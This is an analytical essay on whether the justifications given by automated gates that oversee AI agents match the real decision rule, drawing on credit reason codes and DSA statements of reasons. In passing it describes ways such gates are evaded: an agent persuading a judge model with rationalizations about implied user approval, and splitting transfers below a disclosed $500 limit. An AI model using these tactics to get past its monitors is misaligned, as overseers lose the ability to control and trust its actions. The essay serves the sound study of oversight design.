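# Do written justifications for automated oversight decisions reflect the real decision rule?

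## How automated oversight decides and where its written reasons come from

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to do things such as run commands, edit files and send payments. Many companies now put an automated gate between the agent and those tools. The gate gives one of three verdicts on each action the agent proposes: allow, deny or escalate to a person. Often it also gives a justification, which is a sentence or a paragraph long. Engineers use these justifications to track down false alarms, auditors use them to learn how the gate behaves, and the agent uses them to choose its next step. All of them assume that the justification matches the gate's decision rule, meaning whatever maps the facts of a case to a verdict. Whether it does depends a good deal on how the gate produces the justification.

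OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, the manual page for one check in the company's guardrails library, gives a simple example. A user asks for the weather in Tokyo. The agent calls a weather tool and, in the same step, tries to wire 1,000 to a recipient listed as "unknown". The gate blocks the transfer. Suppose it attaches this justification: "The user asked about the weather in Tokyo. The agent attempted to send 1,000 to an unknown recipient. A transfer has nothing to do with the weather, so the gate denied the call."

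Anyone with the log can check the first two sentences. The third is harder to check because the word "so" claims that those facts led to the refusal. A gate that refuses every transfer to a recipient outside an approved list would have stopped the same call, and so would one that refuses every transfer above 500. Neither rule depends on what the user asked for. The same paragraph could plausibly accompany a refusal under any of the three rules, but it would be true under only one. If the user later asks the agent to pay a new plumber, a reader who believed the paragraph would expect the payment to go through, but the approved-list rule would block it.

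### What would make a justification true

A written justification raises three separate questions: whether the verdict was right, whether the stated facts are true, and whether those facts produced the verdict. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

A written justification can report the real cause of a decision even when the decision is wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge model, a language model that issues verdicts on the actions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In a test on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, the judge allowed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger, for example a force-push (a command that overwrites shared code history), but then treated something the user had written, such as "Clean up the PR", as permission. By Anthropic's account, the remark led the judge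 to allow the action, so a justification that cited it would be accurate about both the user's words and the cause of the decision.

The weather paragraph under an approved-list rule is the reverse case, since the verdict is sound and the stated facts are true, but the stated cause is wrong. A gate might also refuse a payment to a supplier of ten years because a database lookup failed and returned the supplier as unknown. The reason "Recipient unknown" is then false, but it accurately states why the gate refused the payment.

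Researchers have a vocabulary for the question about causes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate how convincing an explanation is to people from how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. A justification is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if its stated reasons are those that produced the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which suits gates well, since a text can name two of the three facts that mattered. A rationalization is a justification composed to fit a verdict that the gate reached on other grounds. It needs no intent to deceive. (Some authors use the word more loosely. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, apply it to any justification that a language model generates for a decision.)

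People's explanations of their own choices can also leave out what influenced them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favored the pair on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned the pair's position, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

Matching verdicts are weak evidence that the same rule produced them. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many tests of faithfulness rest on the unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The three rules for the Tokyo transfer are a counterexample. A long log of verdicts reduces the number of possible rules, but several may still fit.

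### Three kinds of decision rule

The easiest decision rule to inspect is a set of written rules run by a policy engine, a program that determines which rules cover a request and applies them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) made a policy engine for agents generally available on March 3, 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway intercepts traffic between the agent and its tools and checks each request against rules written in Cedar, an open-source policy language.

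AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives two such rules for a retailer. One permits refunds below $500, and the other forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. Cedar denies anything that no rule permits, and a forbidding rule overrides a permitting one, so the order of evaluation makes no difference and identical requests get identical verdicts. A $450 refund on a month-old order is allowed. A $600 refund on the same order is denied because no rule permits it, so the gate has no specific rule to cite as the reason. A $450 refund on a four-month-old order is denied because the second rule forbids it, and the gate can cite that rule.

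A scoring model instead turns the request into a number, and the gate denies the request when the number reaches a cut-off. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, a walkthrough on a developer site, sets up this kind of gate to block violent content. The gateway intercepts a request, an Amazon content filter returns confidence scores for it, and a Cedar rule compares the scores with thresholds that the rule's author chose. Only that comparison is written in the rule. "The violence score exceeded the threshold" would be a faithful account of the last step, but it would leave out what made the score high, which is probably what the reader wanted to know.

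The third kind is a judge model, which applies instructions in ordinary language to a record of the session. Claude Code's auto mode uses one, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions in current versions. Claude Code first applies the user's own allow, ask and deny rules, with some exceptions, then approves most read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder. The judge reviews the remaining actions. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable reviewer for actions that need to leave its sandbox (the restricted area in which it normally runs). Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its workload with 10,000 actions, of which the reviewer assesses 720 and refuses 7. They concede that the design "sacrifices determinism for expressivity",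 meaning that the reviewer can consider what the user meant but nobody can guarantee its verdict in advance.

A deployed gate usually has several layers of different kinds of rules, and a justification can't be accurate unless it identifies the right layer. Sometimes no layer reached a verdict. Claude Code blocks an action when the judge's answer is missing or unreadable, and Anthropic documents separate wording for that case so that users don't mistake a failed check for a finding of danger. AWS warns that if the gateway lacks certain permissions of its own, it denies every tool call, even where a rule permits the call. Explaining the denial of a permitted call with "no rule permits this" would be false, because the actual cause is the gateway's missing permissions.

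### Five ways to produce the text

The oldest method is a template, a fixed text attached to the rule that fired. In OpenAI's *Rules*, which covers the command rules for Codex, whoever writes a rule can add a `justification` string, which Codex may show when it rejects a command. The page's example for a forbidden command is "Use `rg` instead of `grep`", both text-search tools. This is about as close to the decision rule as prose gets, but the justification can still fail to match the decision. Codex checks any sample commands supplied with a rule against its pattern when it loads the file, but the justification only has to be non-empty and readable, so someone can widen the pattern and leave the old justification in place. The string also explains why the rule exists, not why a particular command matched it. When several rules match, Codex applies the strictest decision, so a message that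 used a milder rule's justification would explain a decision Codex didn't make.

Templates provide little information when no rule fired. The sample denial in AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* reads "No policy applies to the request (denied by default)". If the gateway is working properly, this message is entirely faithful but nearly useless to the person who wanted the refund. Builders are therefore tempted to have a language model write the explanation instead.

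In the second method, a language model explains the policy engine's verdict in prose. The verdict is as reliable as before, but the model may introduce errors when it translates it. AWS uses a model for the reverse task, drafting Cedar rules from plain language, and checks the drafts with software. The software first confirms that the rules refer to real tools and parameters, then converts them to formulas and looks for errors such as a rule that can never permit anything. Prose generated from a rule isn't checked this way unless someone builds a tool to do it.

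A written reason can be wrong in a small way that is easy to miss. In its explanation of the refund rules, AWS writes that the gate will always deny a refund over $500. That is correct, but the rule permits only amounts below $500, so the gate also denies a refund of exactly $500. A customer refused at that amount and told "we deny refunds over $500" has been given a false reason. A written reason can also be incomplete. A $600 refund on a four-month-old order fails on both the amount and the date, and either would be enough alone. Each is a minimal sufficient reason, meaning a smallest set of facts that fixes the verdict whatever the other facts are. A narrator that mentions only the date gives the customer a real reason but leaves out the other one. If the builder gives the narrator only the case and the verdict, without the rule that fired, the narrator can only guess at the reason.

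A scoring model has no rule text to translate, so in the third method a language model describes the feature weights, which are numbers for how much each input pushed the score up or down. Suppose an invented model starts every transfer at 0.42 and adds 0.25 for a new recipient, 0.10 for a large amount and 0.05 for a late hour, with a cut-off of 0.70. A transfer with all three features scores 0.82 and is denied. Without the new recipient it would score 0.57 and go through. Without the large amount it would score 0.72 and still be denied, so "Denied because of the large amount" cites a factor that raised the score but could not have changed the verdict by itself. Removing both the large amount and the late hour, however, would lower the score to 0.67, under the cut-off. Which factors count as the reason therefore depends partly on which changes are considered. Auditors make that choice explicit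 when they score necessity (how often changing a cited factor changes the verdict) or sufficiency (how often the verdict stays the same when only the cited factor is held fixed).

Real scoring models rarely come with such clear weights. Engineers estimate them, often by fitting a simpler model that approximates the original, so a written explanation can be wrong because the weights misdescribe the model or because the text misreports the weights. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite work by Serafim and colleagues in which language models given accurate feature weights over-interpreted them, left some out or invented causal claims. They recommend restricting the language model to a fixed output format and checking what it writes against the weights.

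The fourth method asks a judge model to explain its verdict afterwards. The explanation did not cause the verdict, because the verdict came first, but it could still correctly report what did. The problem, according to Herrewijnen and colleagues, who draw on an argument by Sarkar, is that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its prediction, with no information about how the prediction came about. The best argument for these explanations is that the same model processes the same facts both times, so whatever swayed the verdict has a fair chance of appearing in the text. That is a reason to hope the explanation is a good guess, but it gives an auditor nothing to check.

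A short label can have the same weakness. When Claude Code's judge blocks an action, the reason in most sessions is the name of the rule it matched, such as "[Data Exfiltration]". The rules are written in prose, and a language model judges whether an action matches one, so the label is only as faithful as the judge, even though it looks like a template.

In the fifth method, the judge reasons first and gives its verdict at the end, so the written reasoning can influence the verdict. But it may not have done so, because the model may have settled on the answer before writing anything, or a detail that the reasoning never mentions may have decided the case.

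At launch, Anthropic described auto mode as combining a bare verdict with this fifth method. The judge first gave a single-token answer, block or allow, with no reasoning. Only if the answer was "block" did it review the same material again and reason in writing before deciding. On 10,000 ordinary actions, the first pass flagged 8.5% of harmless ones, and the second pass reduced that to 0.4%. So the great majority of allowed actions had no written reason, and a denial required two "block" answers, only the second of which the written reasoning could explain.

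The judge's written reasons also depend on what it reads. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from the judge's input because an agent can persuade the judge with rationalizations such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the manual page for the Codex reviewer, lists the agent's visible updates to the user as part of what the reviewer sees. That reviewer's justifications could therefore repeat the agent's explanation of its own actions.

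OpenAI's page also doesn't specify whether the reviewer writes its rationale before or after it decides, so an auditor would have to ask the company. The answer also matters for the agent, because Codex passes the rationale for a denial back to it with an instruction to find a materially safer path. Trębacz and colleagues report that the agent finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. If the rationale misstates why the action was denied, the agent will try to fix the wrong problem.

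### A verdict with the reason switched off

OpenAI's guardrails library, the source of the Tokyo case, separates the verdict from the written reasons unusually clearly. Its prompt-injection check uses a language model to judge whether an action fits the user's goal. The model returns `flagged`, a yes or no, and `confidence`, a number between 0 and 1 that the gate compares with a threshold. A setting called `include_reasoning`, off by default, adds two fields: `observation`, which describes the action, and `evidence`, which cites the parts of the conversation that support the decision. OpenAI recommends using the setting for development and debugging and leaving it off in production. It reports that omitting the reasoning cuts median response time by 40% on average while maintaining detection performance.

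The gate therefore works without written reasons, so we can't assume that they drive its decisions when they are present. They could still be faithful, since a person can also decide well in silence and explain honestly when asked. In another of the library's checks, which looks for unsupported factual claims, the order of the fields also suggests that the reasons may not drive the decision. In a mirrored copy of the code change *Parameterize LLM returning reasoning*, the prompt lists the requested fields in the order `flagged`, `confidence`, `reasoning`. A language model writes from left to right, so if it keeps to that order and does no hidden reasoning beforehand, it writes the explanation after the verdict.

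The switch can also mislead anyone investigating a denial. An investigator can turn the reasoning on and rerun the recorded case, but the resulting explanation will be about the second run, not the one that produced the disputed verdict. Asking for reasons changes the prompt and the output that the model has to produce, and Herrewijnen and colleagues cite several studies in which requesting an explanation altered how accurately a model answered. OpenAI's finding that performance holds up is an average over a benchmark, so it does not guarantee the same verdict, for the same cause, on the one transfer under investigation.

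## What lenders learned from reason codes

For about half a century, US lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit, and many of those refusals come from a scoring formula. A credit scorecard is far easier to inspect than a judge model, because anyone who has it can recompute a refusal by hand. Even so, one refusal can have several accurate explanations, and an accurate explanation can be useless to the applicant.

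### What the law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns down an application to give the applicant specific reasons or notice of the right to ask for them. Regulation B sets the detailed rules, and the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation of them. Lenders usually comply by sending reason codes, short standard statements of factors that counted against the applicant, such as "length of employment" or "unable to verify income".

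The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, which covers these notices, requires reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that relies on a scoring system can cite only factors that the system scores. It must also disclose any principal reason for a refusal, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The comment's example is "age of automobile".

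The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons either, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

A lender's stated reason is insufficient if it only cites internal standards or says the applicant's score was too low, according to the clause quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, a thread on a bankers' forum. The lender also can't just tick whichever box on the sample form comes closest. CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal regulations, carries the Federal Reserve's parallel version of the rule, which gives the example of a lender that considers only bank references. That lender should write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would describe a factor it never used.

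These rules still leave open which of the scored factors are the principal ones. For scorecards, the CFPB describes two acceptable methods. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. The average can come from applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score, or from all applicants. A lender may use a different method if it produces results "substantially similar" to those of either one.

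### One scorecard, two first reasons

An invented example shows how much the comparison matters. A lender's scorecard has four factors and a cut-off of 180. An applicant scores 150, so the lender refuses the application.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Maximum | Average among applicants who just passed | Shortfall from maximum | Shortfall from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilization | 15 | 60 | 24 | 45 | 9 |
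| Age of oldest account | 25 | 50 | 48 | 25 | 23 |
| Recent inquiries | 20 | 30 | 27 | 10 | 7 |
| Payment history | 90 | 100 | 92 | 10 | 2 |

(Card utilization is the share of a credit limit that the borrower is using. Lower utilization earns more points.)

The reasons the applicant is given depend on the baseline, even though either list comes from the true scorecard and the arithmetic is correct. Utilization is the first reason when the applicant is compared with the maximum score. The age of the oldest account comes first, with utilization a distant second, when the comparison is with applicants who barely passed.

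The baseline that the CFPB names puts account age first, though the applicant can improve it only by waiting, and even the full 50 points for it would bring the total to 175, which is still a refusal. Full points for utilization would bring the total to 195, enough for approval. No other factor could reverse the refusal by itself, since inquiries and payment history could each add only 10 more points.

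That doesn't make the maximum a better baseline in general. People who just passed averaged only 24 of the 60 points for utilization, so high utilization didn't keep them out. This applicant differs from them in having a short credit history. "Why did they pass when I failed?" and "What could I change?" are both reasonable questions, but they have different answers on this scorecard. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that neither of the CFPB's methods compares the applicant with the decision boundary, the comparison that matters most for the second question.

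A lender that measured from the maximum would also have to argue that its results were substantially similar to those of a named method. For this applicant, the similarity depends on how many reasons the lender gives. Changing the baseline would only reverse the order of the factors in a notice with two reasons, but it would change which factor appears in a notice with one.

The two named methods can also disagree. Suppose the average across all applicants is 40 points for utilization and 35 for account age. The shortfalls are then 25 and 10, so utilization comes first again. The lender could defend either notice by citing the same paragraph of the interpretation.

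### Reasons from machine-learning models

Subtracting points works because a scorecard is additive, meaning each factor earns its points regardless of the others. Many machine-learning models aren't additive. In these models, a large balance might matter a lot for someone with a new account and hardly at all for someone with an old one, so it has no fixed number of points to subtract.

Lenders often explain a model's predictions with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing what a team produces among its members. Here the members are the applicant's features and the product is the model's prediction. The calculation starts with a baseline applicant, switches the features one at a time to the real applicant's values, and records how far the prediction moves at each step. Because a feature's effect may depend on which others have already switched, the calculation repeats this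 for every possible order and averages the results for each feature. These averages add up to the difference between the predictions for the real applicant and the baseline.

On an additive scorecard the order makes no difference, and each factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points minus the baseline's. With the just-passed applicants as the baseline, the values in the example are -9, -23, -7 and -2. They sum to -41, the gap between the applicant's 150 and the group's average of 191. So the CFPB's method for scorecards gives the same result as a Shapley calculation with that baseline, and choosing a baseline is still a problem when using Shapley values.

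Shapley values can also produce identical reasons for models that respond differently to the same change, a problem scorecards don't have. Suppose a model uses two warning signs, a missed payment and a nearly full credit card, and a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default exceeds 10%. The baseline applicant has neither sign and a risk of 4%, while the real applicant has both and a risk of 16%. If the model raises the risk only when both signs are present, clearing either one brings it back to 4% and reverses the refusal. If the model raises the risk to 16% when at least one sign is present, clearing just one changes nothing. Each sign gets a Shapley value of 6 percentage points in both cases, so the applicant would receive the same list of reasons.

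With hundreds of features, nobody can compute every order, so lenders use software that approximates the values. The best-known package is SHAP. A common alternative, LIME, generates variations of the applicant's data, has the model score them, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the closest variations the most weight. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

### How well commercial tools pick reasons

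FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organization, tested explanation tools for credit models with two researchers at Stanford's business school. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, trained credit models on a sample of US credit-bureau records from 2009 to 2017 and treated anyone with a predicted default risk above 10% as refused. They sampled 3,000 refused credit-card applicants and asked companies that sell explanation tools to name the four features that drove each refusal. Five companies did so, and the researchers added four open-source tools, for a total of nine sets of answers.

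The models included a logistic regression, which works much like a scorecard, and two complex models with hundreds of features, a neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Nobody had a list of the true reasons, so the researchers tested the answers indirectly. For each refused applicant, they found the other applicant who was most similar on the four named features. If those features explained the refusal, the model should refuse that applicant too, so this is close to a test of sufficiency. They also changed the four features, in a favorable direction where possible, and measured how far the predicted risk fell, which is close to a test of necessity. As a benchmark, they ran both tests on four features chosen at random.

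| Model explained | How the four features were chosen | Look-alikes the model accepted | Applicants approved after all four changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models | SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | 13% |
| Complex models | LIME | 28% | 3% |
| Complex models | At random | 33% | 2% |
| Logistic regression | SHAP, largest positive values | 9% | 9% |
| Logistic regression | LIME | 18% | 16% |
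| Logistic regression | At random | 27% | 2% |

The complex models refused 67% of look-alikes matched on four arbitrary features, so a tool that picked its reasons at random would have seemed right about two-thirds of the time. LIME's 72% was only slightly better, though it might have looked respectable without this random benchmark.

SHAP's 96% is much more impressive, but the look-alike test has a weakness. Features in a credit file tend to move together, so someone who matches the applicant on one feature probably resembles the applicant on several others. A tool could therefore pass by naming a feature that is only correlated with the real cause. Blattner and Spiess checked for this by swapping each named feature for the one most closely correlated with it. On the complex models, changing the features that SHAP picked always lowered the predicted risk by more than changing the correlated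 features did. For LIME, this was true on slightly more than half of the models.

A small choice about how to rank features also made a large difference. The SHAP entries in the table kept only features that pushed the risk up. Two other entries ranked features by the size of their effect in either direction, so a feature that helped the applicant could appear among the reasons for refusal. On the complex models, the worst of all the SHAP entries had a look-alike acceptance rate of 24%, compared with 6% for the worst entry that kept only features that pushed the risk up.

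Two tools that both did well in testing could also give the same applicant lists with only about half their reasons in common. On the complex models, pairs of the better SHAP entries shared an average of 1.8 out of 4 features for the same applicant and model. Lenders often group related features into broader categories before they write a notice, but the more detailed groupings raised the overlap only to between 2.1 and 2.3.

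Even the best lists rarely showed applicants how to get approved. Changing all four listed features won approval for at most 15% of applicants on the complex models, partly because many applicants were far above the cut-off and partly because each of several hundred features carries little weight. When the researchers asked companies for a feasible path to approval within a year, ideally with no more than four changes, the proposals averaged seven or eight changes for the simple models, 62 for XGBoost and 137 for the neural network.

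All of these figures describe the features that a lender would use to write a notice. The researchers couldn't test the next step, translating those features into reason codes, because the data provider had masked some of the features' names. That step can only lose information, and it loses more when the model has more features to fit into four lines.

### Reasons that the applicant can't use

Barocas and colleagues compare reason codes with counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to approval: "Had you earned $5,000 more, your request would have been approved." They see a reason code as closer to a justification for the refusal and a counterfactual as guidance for next time. Applicants who get only the counterfactual may never learn that another factor counted heavily against them, and those who get only the reason code may not know what to do about it.

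Counterfactuals rest on assumptions too. An applicant who changes jobs to reach the income the explanation specified also resets their length of employment, and might still be rejected if the model uses that factor. In that case, an applicant who waits for a raise gains on both factors and needs a smaller increase than the explanation specified. The lender also has to put income and years of employment on a common scale to decide which change is "smallest", and the data alone don't determine that scale.

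The more worrying part of their argument is that the lender chooses the baseline, the scale and the method, while the applicant sees only the result. In the invented scorecard, a lender that did not want to discuss utilization could list account age first without stating anything false. Giving applicants many explanations, or letting them try out changes, would weaken the lender's control over the explanation, but it would eventually reveal the model, which lenders want to keep secret.

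In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) measured how often standard reasons fail as guidance. A feature's score is the share of possible changes to that feature alone that would turn the refusal into an approval. In one small example, the applicant is a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. Reducing the number of loans to two or none works, but reducing it to one doesn't, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Age scores 0 because nobody can change it.

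They trained models on three public lending datasets and listed up to four top features for each refusal. On home-equity data from the scoring company FICO, with a logistic regression, 77.3% of the SHAP lists contained no feature that could reverse the refusal on its own. The figure for LIME was 92.7%. Removing features that nobody can change, such as age, lowered SHAP's figure only slightly, to 70.3%. With the same type of model, SHAP's figure was 46.8% on one of the other datasets and 100% on the third.

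The explanation tool accounts for only part of that. In the FICO data, 22.2% of refused applicants had no recourse, meaning that no change open to them would have led to approval. Another 36.8% needed to change at least two features together. Even a perfect list would have failed this test for these two groups, which make up 59% of refused applicants. The other 41.0% could have succeeded by changing one feature. SHAP named at least one such feature for 22.7% of all refused applicants, slightly more than half of those who had one. LIME did so for fewer than a fifth.

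Knowing the right feature may not be enough either. In another experiment, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with a monthly income of $4,100 for whom the only income change that would have led to approval was a drop of at least $581. Another applicant, who was using 99% of the available credit, would have been approved at 66% utilization but not at 55%. A notice that read "monthly income" would have led the first applicant to try to earn more, and one that read "credit utilization" would have led the second to cut it too far.

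These are serious failures of guidance, but they don't show that the reasons were unfaithful. In the invented two-sign model, where either sign is enough for a refusal, both signs are real causes, but an applicant who has both and fixes one is still refused. Cheon and colleagues propose withholding explanations from people who have no recourse and alerting developers or regulators instead, but Regulation B entitles those people to the principal reasons. They may also have the most cause to contest the decision.

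Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, offer some defense of plain reason codes. Following up doubts that Barocas and colleagues raised about counterfactuals, they asked 100 people which courses students rejected for internships should take before reapplying. Each participant saw one counterfactual for some students and reason codes, in the form of a ranked list of the three most important skills, for others. The reapplications succeeded 78.5% of the time with counterfactuals and 77.2% with reason codes, a difference well within chance.

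Reason codes did better when the course timetable, which the algorithm did not account for, made the counterfactual's suggestion slow to follow. Successful plans then took an average of 2.47 semesters with reason codes and 2.90 with counterfactuals, since most people followed the counterfactual. Participants still preferred counterfactuals by 74% to 26%. In a later experiment, showing two counterfactuals raised success to 88.1%, compared with 72.3% for reason codes, though the plans were still slower when the timetable caused delays.

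The reason codes in this study were better than most credit applicants can expect. The decision rule was additive and used only four skills, students could improve all of them, and participants knew that more of each was better. The codes also ranked the skills by their weight in a formula that was the same for every student. They therefore disclosed part of the rule itself, whereas a lender's codes show where one applicant fell short. The result supports giving people an accurate ranking of what matters, but it gives little support for listing four features from a model with hundreds.

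### The rules after the 2025 withdrawals

The CFPB addressed machine-learning models in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it rejected the excuse that a lender's technology is "too complicated, too opaque in its decision-making, or too new" (quoted in CU Times' *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning*, 2022). Blattner and Spiess note that the CFPB also reminded lenders that use an approximate explanation method to validate its accuracy, but didn't specify how.

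Under Circular 2023-03, a lender that uses Regulation B's checklist of sample reasons complies with the law only if the reasons it ticks are specific and are the principal ones, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications Based on AI* (2023), from the law firm Cooley, gives the circular's example of a lender that penalizes applicants for where they shop. "Purchasing history" would be too vague a reason, so the lender would have to add details such as the type of business or the goods.

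The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, as its page *Withdrawn Guidance* records. The withdrawal didn't repeal the Act or the regulation. In August 2026 the official interpretation still required lenders to disclose the actual reasons for a refusal and the factors actually scored, and the warning against ticking the closest box was still in the rules. A lender that can't explain its model therefore gained no legal excuse. It lost a plain statement that complexity isn't one, along with the reminder to validate explanation tools. Even in 2022, a credit union lobbyist told CU Times that the first circular contained no new interpretation of Regulation B. (The European Union has separate duties to explain automated decisions.)

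### What carries over to gates

The most useful provision for builders of gates covers systems with several parts. If an applicant fails the scorecard, the CFPB requires reasons from the scorecard. If the applicant passes it but fails a loan officer's review, the reasons must come from the review, even if the officer considered factors that the scorecard had also counted. If the score falls between a clear pass and a clear fail and the officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the scorecard and the review. An automatic refusal, such as one for a past bankruptcy, must cite the specific factor that triggered it.

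A layered gate can adopt the lenders' rule almost word for word. When a user's own deny rule blocks an action, the justification should cite that rule, not a judge model's opinion of the action. The gray band resembles the two-pass review that Claude Code's auto mode had at launch. Under the lenders' rule, a denial from that review would need reasons from both passes, but the first pass gave none.

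The ban on empty reasons also carries over to automated oversight. "The violence score exceeded the threshold" and "blocked by policy" are the kind of reason that Regulation B rejects. The rule against ticking the closest box applies to any judge model that must choose its reason from a fixed list of labels. If no label matches the actual reason for its decision, the model will probably pick the nearest one, and the log will contain a false reason. An "other" label with room for details at least makes an accurate answer possible.

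Builders can also keep the cause of a denial separate from its remedy. The invented scorecard shows that the largest shortfall and the most effective fix can be different factors, and an agent that receives a denial will usually try to act on it. A record could have one field for the cause and another for a change that reversed the denial when the builder ran the changed action through the gate. Several rules may deny the same action at once, so removing the cited cause won't always be enough.

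Stating exactly what would change a decision carries a risk that lenders also know about. Barocas and colleagues warn that people can change the features an explanation highlights without doing what the lender hoped. If an attacker controls the agent, a message from the gate that a transfer would pass below $500 lets the attacker avoid the limit by sending several transfers of $499. The auditor can receive a more detailed justification than the agent, as long as the two don't contradict each other.

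The arithmetic is much harder to transfer because a judge model, unlike a scorecard, is neither fixed nor additive. A scorecard gives the same applicant 150 points every time, so an auditor can recompute any shortfall, but a judge model may return a different verdict on the same record. Its verdict also depends on how the parts of the record combine. In Anthropic's force-push example, the user's remark "Clean up the PR" mattered because of the command that followed it, and it might have made no difference beside a harmless command. Assigning points to the remark would require averaging its effect over many altered versions of the session, as Shapley values do.

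Measuring how much a user's remark affected a decision about a shell command requires a baseline. A lender can compute the average points of applicants who just passed, but there is no obvious equivalent for a shell command. An auditor could delete the remark, or replace it with a neutral one or an explicit refusal of permission. Each choice might give the remark a different weight, so auditors should report which option they used.

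The legal standard is also weaker for a judge model than for a scorecard. If a scorecard has four factors, an auditor can reject any fifth reason because the system never scored it. A judge model takes in the whole session record, so in some sense it "considered" every word. An auditor can check a reason against the judge's input and catch one that cites something the judge never received, such as an agent's message that the builder had removed. But this check can't distinguish the facts that produced the verdict from others in the input.

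## What legal duties to state reasons require, and how false reasons are exposed

A lender sends its reasons to one applicant, who usually has nothing to compare them with. Online platforms in the European Union (EU) must also send their reasons to a public database, so outsiders can compare them with what the same companies report elsewhere. Courts have been catching false reasons for much longer, mainly with evidence from outside the explanation.

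### Statements of reasons from online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms and other services that host content. Its Article 17, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires a hosting service to give users a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it restricts their content for being illegal or breaking the service's terms. The duty covers demoting a post as well as removing it.

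The statement must set out the facts behind the decision, the ground for it and the ways to challenge it. It must also disclose whether the platform used automated means to detect the content or make the decision. *Article 17* requires the legal or contractual ground "relied on", which suggests the ground that actually produced the decision. It also requires an explanation of why the content conflicts with that ground. A platform could write that explanation afterwards, using an argument nobody had thought of when the post was removed.

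How specific the explanation must be is disputed. The German civil rights organization GFF argues in a complaint about YouTube that a statement must fit the individual case and identify which aspect of the content is at issue. On that reading, "this video violates our spam policy" would be insufficient unless the notice also identified the offending link or passage.

Platforms send their statements to the DSA Transparency Database, which anyone can search or download, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The entries describe each action but don't identify the post or the user, so outsiders can't check whether the stated reason fits the removed post. Outsiders can still check whether a platform's entries agree with the totals it publishes in its periodic transparency reports. If the two conflict, at least one is wrong, but agreement wouldn't prove that the reasons are faithful.

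*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) makes this comparison for all 630.27 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the second half of 2025. The Commission had just standardized the transparency reports, so the figures should have matched. The table below covers actions that platforms took to enforce their own terms without a notice from outside.

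| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the transparency report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| YouTube (without ads) | 0.17 | 29.95 |

Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest reported about as many actions as they entered in the database, but YouTube reported more than 170 times as many, and Snapchat and LinkedIn reported nearly 30 times as many.

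Some of the conflicts concern the reasons themselves. Snapchat's database entries attribute about 1.76 million actions to outside notices of illegal content, while its report attributes only 2,961 to them. X reported 388,095 such actions and entered none in the database. A user who is told that someone reported their post might respond differently from one who is told that the platform found it on its own.

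The platforms' accounts of automation are no more consistent. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no database entry as fully automated. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) noted the same conflict in earlier data. Pinterest's entries overwhelmingly describe content that people detected and decisions that were only partly automated, yet its report attributes very high levels of moderation to automation alone. X marked nearly all of its entries as non-automated, but it often acted almost instantly, which gives outsiders reason to doubt that label even without access to its systems.

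For YouTube's ads, the two sources' totals differed by less than 2%, but their shares of automated actions were far apart. An auditor who compared only the totals would have concluded that the records agreed.

Many entries also rest on vague grounds. On Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and TikTok, more than 99% of entries recorded actions that the platform took on its own initiative under its terms. Earlier studies that Trujillo and colleagues review found that platforms mostly cite their terms without identifying the provision, and still did so a year after the database opened. LinkedIn and Pinterest state that they report content under their terms even when it also breaks the law, so the entry gives only one of two sufficient grounds for removal. The database has a field for marking this overlap, but only Snapchat used it systematically, in 28.9% of cases.

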